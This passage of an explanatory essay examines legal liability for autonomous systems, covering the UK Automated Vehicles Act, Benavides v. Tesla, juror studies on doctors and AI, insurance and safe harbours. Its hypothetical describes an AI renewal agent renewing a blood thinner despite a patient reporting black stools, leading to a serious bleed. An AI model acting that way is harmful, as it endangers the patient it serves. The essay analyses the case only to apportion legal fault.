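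### Britain makes a company answer for the driving

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 reassigns responsibility more clearly than any of these laws. Before a car can drive itself under the Act, the government must authorise it, and a named company, the "authorised self-driving entity", must take responsibility for how it drives. A licensed operator has further duties on journeys where no one on board could take over. The Act requires safety principles that aim for at least the level of "careful and competent human drivers". Reed and colleagues cite this standard to support their own comparison with humans.

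The Act uses the term "user-in-charge" for a person who could take over the driving. While the car drives itself, she generally cannot be prosecuted for how it drives. She is still responsible for things like insurance, and she must take control if the car issues a proper request. If the car runs a red light while driving itself, the regulator deals with the company. It can fine the company, order it to fix the problem or withdraw its authorisation. A company also commits a crime if it gives the regulator false safety information or withholds safety information.

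Compensation follows an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim first and can then claim against whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The victim has to show that the car caused the accident, but not what was wrong with its software. The insurer is much better placed to argue about the software, because it has lawyers, engineers and a financial reason to pursue the manufacturer.

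Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but the full system has not started. In 2025 the government said it aimed to start it in the second half of 2027 and planned to allow pilots of driverless taxi and bus-like services from spring 2026. Drivers therefore can't rely on the immunity yet.

California made a smaller change in July 2026, when it began letting police issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer of a driverless car they see break a traffic law. The manufacturer must report the notice to the DMV, usually within 72 hours. The notice carries no fine, but the DMV can consider it when deciding whether to restrict a permit. The risk of a restricted permit matters more to a large company than a fine of a few hundred dollars would. The notices don't determine who compensates victims, so victims still have to make an ordinary negligence or product claim.

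### Benavides v. Tesla

The best-known US verdict on automated driving concerns a car that its driver had to supervise. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, when he dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. She died, and he was severely injured. Autopilot had detected the stop sign and the parked car, according to Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc.*

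In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and the rest to McGee. It set compensatory damages at about $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* (2026) reports that the trial judge upheld the verdict on 20 February 2026 and that Tesla appealed. The appeal appears to be pending.

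The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive award has no legal basis, partly because the jury held the driver mainly responsible. That last point is weak, since a company can cause a third of a harm and still have behaved badly enough to deserve punishment. In a brief described in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), a coalition objects more broadly that the verdict would create a duty to adopt safety features that aren't standard in the industry.

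Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times the "net" compensatory damages. If that means three times Tesla's own share, the punitive award would fall to about $128 million. If it means three times the full $129 million in compensatory damages, the limit would be $387 million, which is more than the current punitive award and so would change nothing. The states argue that excessive awards deter useful innovation. Electrek counters that the judge sanctioned Tesla for deliberate misconduct in the case. Tesla had denied having crash data that an outside researcher later recovered.

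If the verdict survives, it will show that a manufacturer can share liability for a crash even when the driver ignored his duty to watch the road. It won't establish how well a driverless car has to drive. A robotaxi company has no inattentive driver to take two-thirds of the blame, but people injured by its cars can't argue that marketing made a driver overconfident, so they would have to show that the driving system was defective or that the company was careless.

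Damages would also be divided differently in Europe. Under the new EU directive, a third party's fault doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. If a court there found a car like McGee's defective, the victims could claim all their compensation from the manufacturer, which would then have to pursue the driver for his share.

### Who pays for a wrong renewal?

Suppose a patient tells the renewal agent that her stools have turned black, a possible sign of internal bleeding. The agent renews her blood thinner anyway, and no doctor sees the renewal before it goes out. Four days later she goes to hospital with a serious bleed, and her losses come to $400,000.

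An investigation finds that the supplier had released a new foundation model and the developer had tested it only on a random sample of requests. The clinic had let the agent renew blood thinners without approval. The supervising doctor checked a weekly sample, which did not include this patient.

| Possible defendant | What the patient would have to show | Its best defence |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | It should have tested cases of bleeding, or the agent was defective | The agent made fewer errors than doctors do |
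| Model supplier | The model was defective, or the supplier failed to warn about a known weakness | It sold a general model, and the developer chose to use it for prescribing |
| Clinic | A careful clinic would have required approval for blood thinners | It followed the developer's instructions |
| Supervising doctor | A competent doctor would have supervised the agent differently | She never saw the request, and the sampling plan was reasonable |

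The claim against the developer is probably the strongest, because a cheap, targeted test would have revealed the problem. The clinic also made a poor choice it could easily have avoided. The claim against the doctor is weak here but would be much stronger if she had approved the renewal herself after seeing the patient's answer. In a scheme like Utah's, the main legal risk may therefore move from doctors to the companies once doctors stop approving each renewal.

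The manufacturer's liability also depends on how the FDA authorized the agent. If the agent received full premarket approval, federal law would block many state-law claims against its manufacturer, as the Supreme Court held for a heart catheter in *Riegel v. Medtronic* in 2008. A 510(k) clearance usually gives much less protection.

A patient who wins her claim may still not collect all her damages. Suppose a jury awards her $400,000 and assigns 60% of the fault to the developer, 25% to the clinic, 10% to the supplier and 5% to the doctor. The developer owes $240,000 but has only $100,000 of insurance and no other money. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the patient collects $260,000. Under the EU directive, if both the developer and the supplier were liable, she could collect from the supplier everything the developer couldn't pay.

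### How jurors treat doctors who follow or reject AI

Research on potential jurors suggests that doctors take a legal risk when they disagree with AI. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave about 2,000 US adults scenarios in which a doctor's treatment decision harmed a patient. Participants judged the doctor more favourably for following an AI's advice to give standard care, but rejecting its advice to give unusual care offered no similar protection.

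In a 2025 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, 1,334 US adults considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When an AI had flagged the bleed, 73% sided with the patient, compared with 50% when the AI had missed it too. For a missed lung cancer, the shares were 79% and 64%. Telling participants how often the AI raised false alarms made them more lenient towards a radiologist who had overruled it.

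A doctor who worries about being sued therefore has a reason to accept the AI's advice, which could worsen automation bias. Clinics could reduce this pressure by recording the AI's error rates and the doctor's reasons for disagreeing. But the experiments used short written scenarios, whereas real jurors hear experts and deliberate together. Court decisions offer little more guidance. Mello and Guha reviewed US cases in 2024 and found 51 decisions on physical injuries involving software, few of which concerned modern AI.

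### Insurance exclusions and contracts that shift the risk

Deployers may find that neither their insurer nor their supplier will cover an agent's mistakes. Since 1 January 2026, US insurers have been able to exclude generative AI from general liability policies using standard wording from Verisk, which drafts policy terms, according to a column in American Banker. The exclusions are optional, and a clinic would normally rely on malpractice cover, and a robotaxi company on motor cover, rather than general liability. Businesses therefore have reason to check their policies, but they may still have some cover.

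The column also reports that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. This growth is less alarming than it looks because few people used generative AI in 2021.

Supplier contracts commonly limit the supplier's liability to 12 months of fees. If a clinic pays the developer $30,000 a year and has to pay a patient $100,000, it can recover at most $30,000 from the developer, even if the developer caused all the harm. This limit doesn't bind the patient, who never signed the contract. The EU directive also bars companies from using contracts to limit their liability to an injured person.

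Large firms can negotiate better terms, and regulators can help. The FCA requires the firms it regulates to ensure that outsourcing suppliers disclose important developments, cooperate with the regulator and give access to relevant data. Reed and colleagues find that these duties have encouraged suppliers to offer special terms to financial firms, but expect AI companies to resist promises about an agent's behaviour because that behaviour is hard to predict.

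### Strict liability, compulsory insurance and safe harbours

Under strict liability, a company would pay whenever its agent caused a specified kind of harm, even if nobody was careless and the product had no defect. Victims would avoid the hardest questions of proof, and the company would have a reason to take precautions a court might never think of. Blycha and colleagues object that without practical ways to manage and insure the risk, strict liability would discourage companies from using agents at all.

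Another objection is that strict liability penalises agents that are safer than people, since human drivers pay only when they are at fault. Waymo's record of 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers suggests that this objection needn't be decisive for robotaxis. If Waymo paid for all of its crashes and human drivers paid for half of theirs, the human drivers would still pay for almost three times as many.

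The idea works less well in medicine. Some patients on blood thinners bleed even when the prescription is right, so a company that paid for every bleed would be insuring the drug's ordinary risks. If it paid only for wrong renewals, a court would again have to decide what a competent prescriber would have done.

Compulsory insurance keeps money available for claims even if a small developer goes bankrupt. Insurers may also demand better evidence of safety before they offer cover. But one fault can produce many claims at once. Suppose 1,000 clinics each have a 1% chance a year of a $500,000 claim, so the insurer expects to pay $5 million a year. If the clinics' errors are independent, it will rarely pay more than $10 million. If all the clinics use the same agent, the average may be the same, but one bad update could cost $500 million. Insurers also have far less claims data for medical and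 financial agents than for robotaxis.

A safe harbour limits a company's liability if the company meets set conditions, such as following an approved standard. It gives developers certainty and may encourage them to adopt good practices early. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems died in committee in March 2026, though its sponsor can reintroduce it, according to Electrek. The RISE Act, introduced in Congress in June 2025, would protect AI developers from some lawsuits over professionals' use of their products if the developers disclosed enough about how those products work. That would leave more of the risk with doctors and clinics.

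Safe harbours are hardest to justify while standards barely specify how well an agent must perform. A company could follow every required process and still release a dangerous agent, leaving the victim to bear the loss. It would also have less reason to do more than the standard requires. A weaker protection would treat compliance as evidence of care but let the claimant show that the company should have done more.

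Britain's system for self-driving cars combines compulsory insurance with something close to strict liability towards the victim, and leaves the insurer and the manufacturer to settle who was at fault. This system would be harder to copy for an agent that pays bills, because nobody has to insure one, and a customer who runs open-source software on her own laptop may have no company to claim against.
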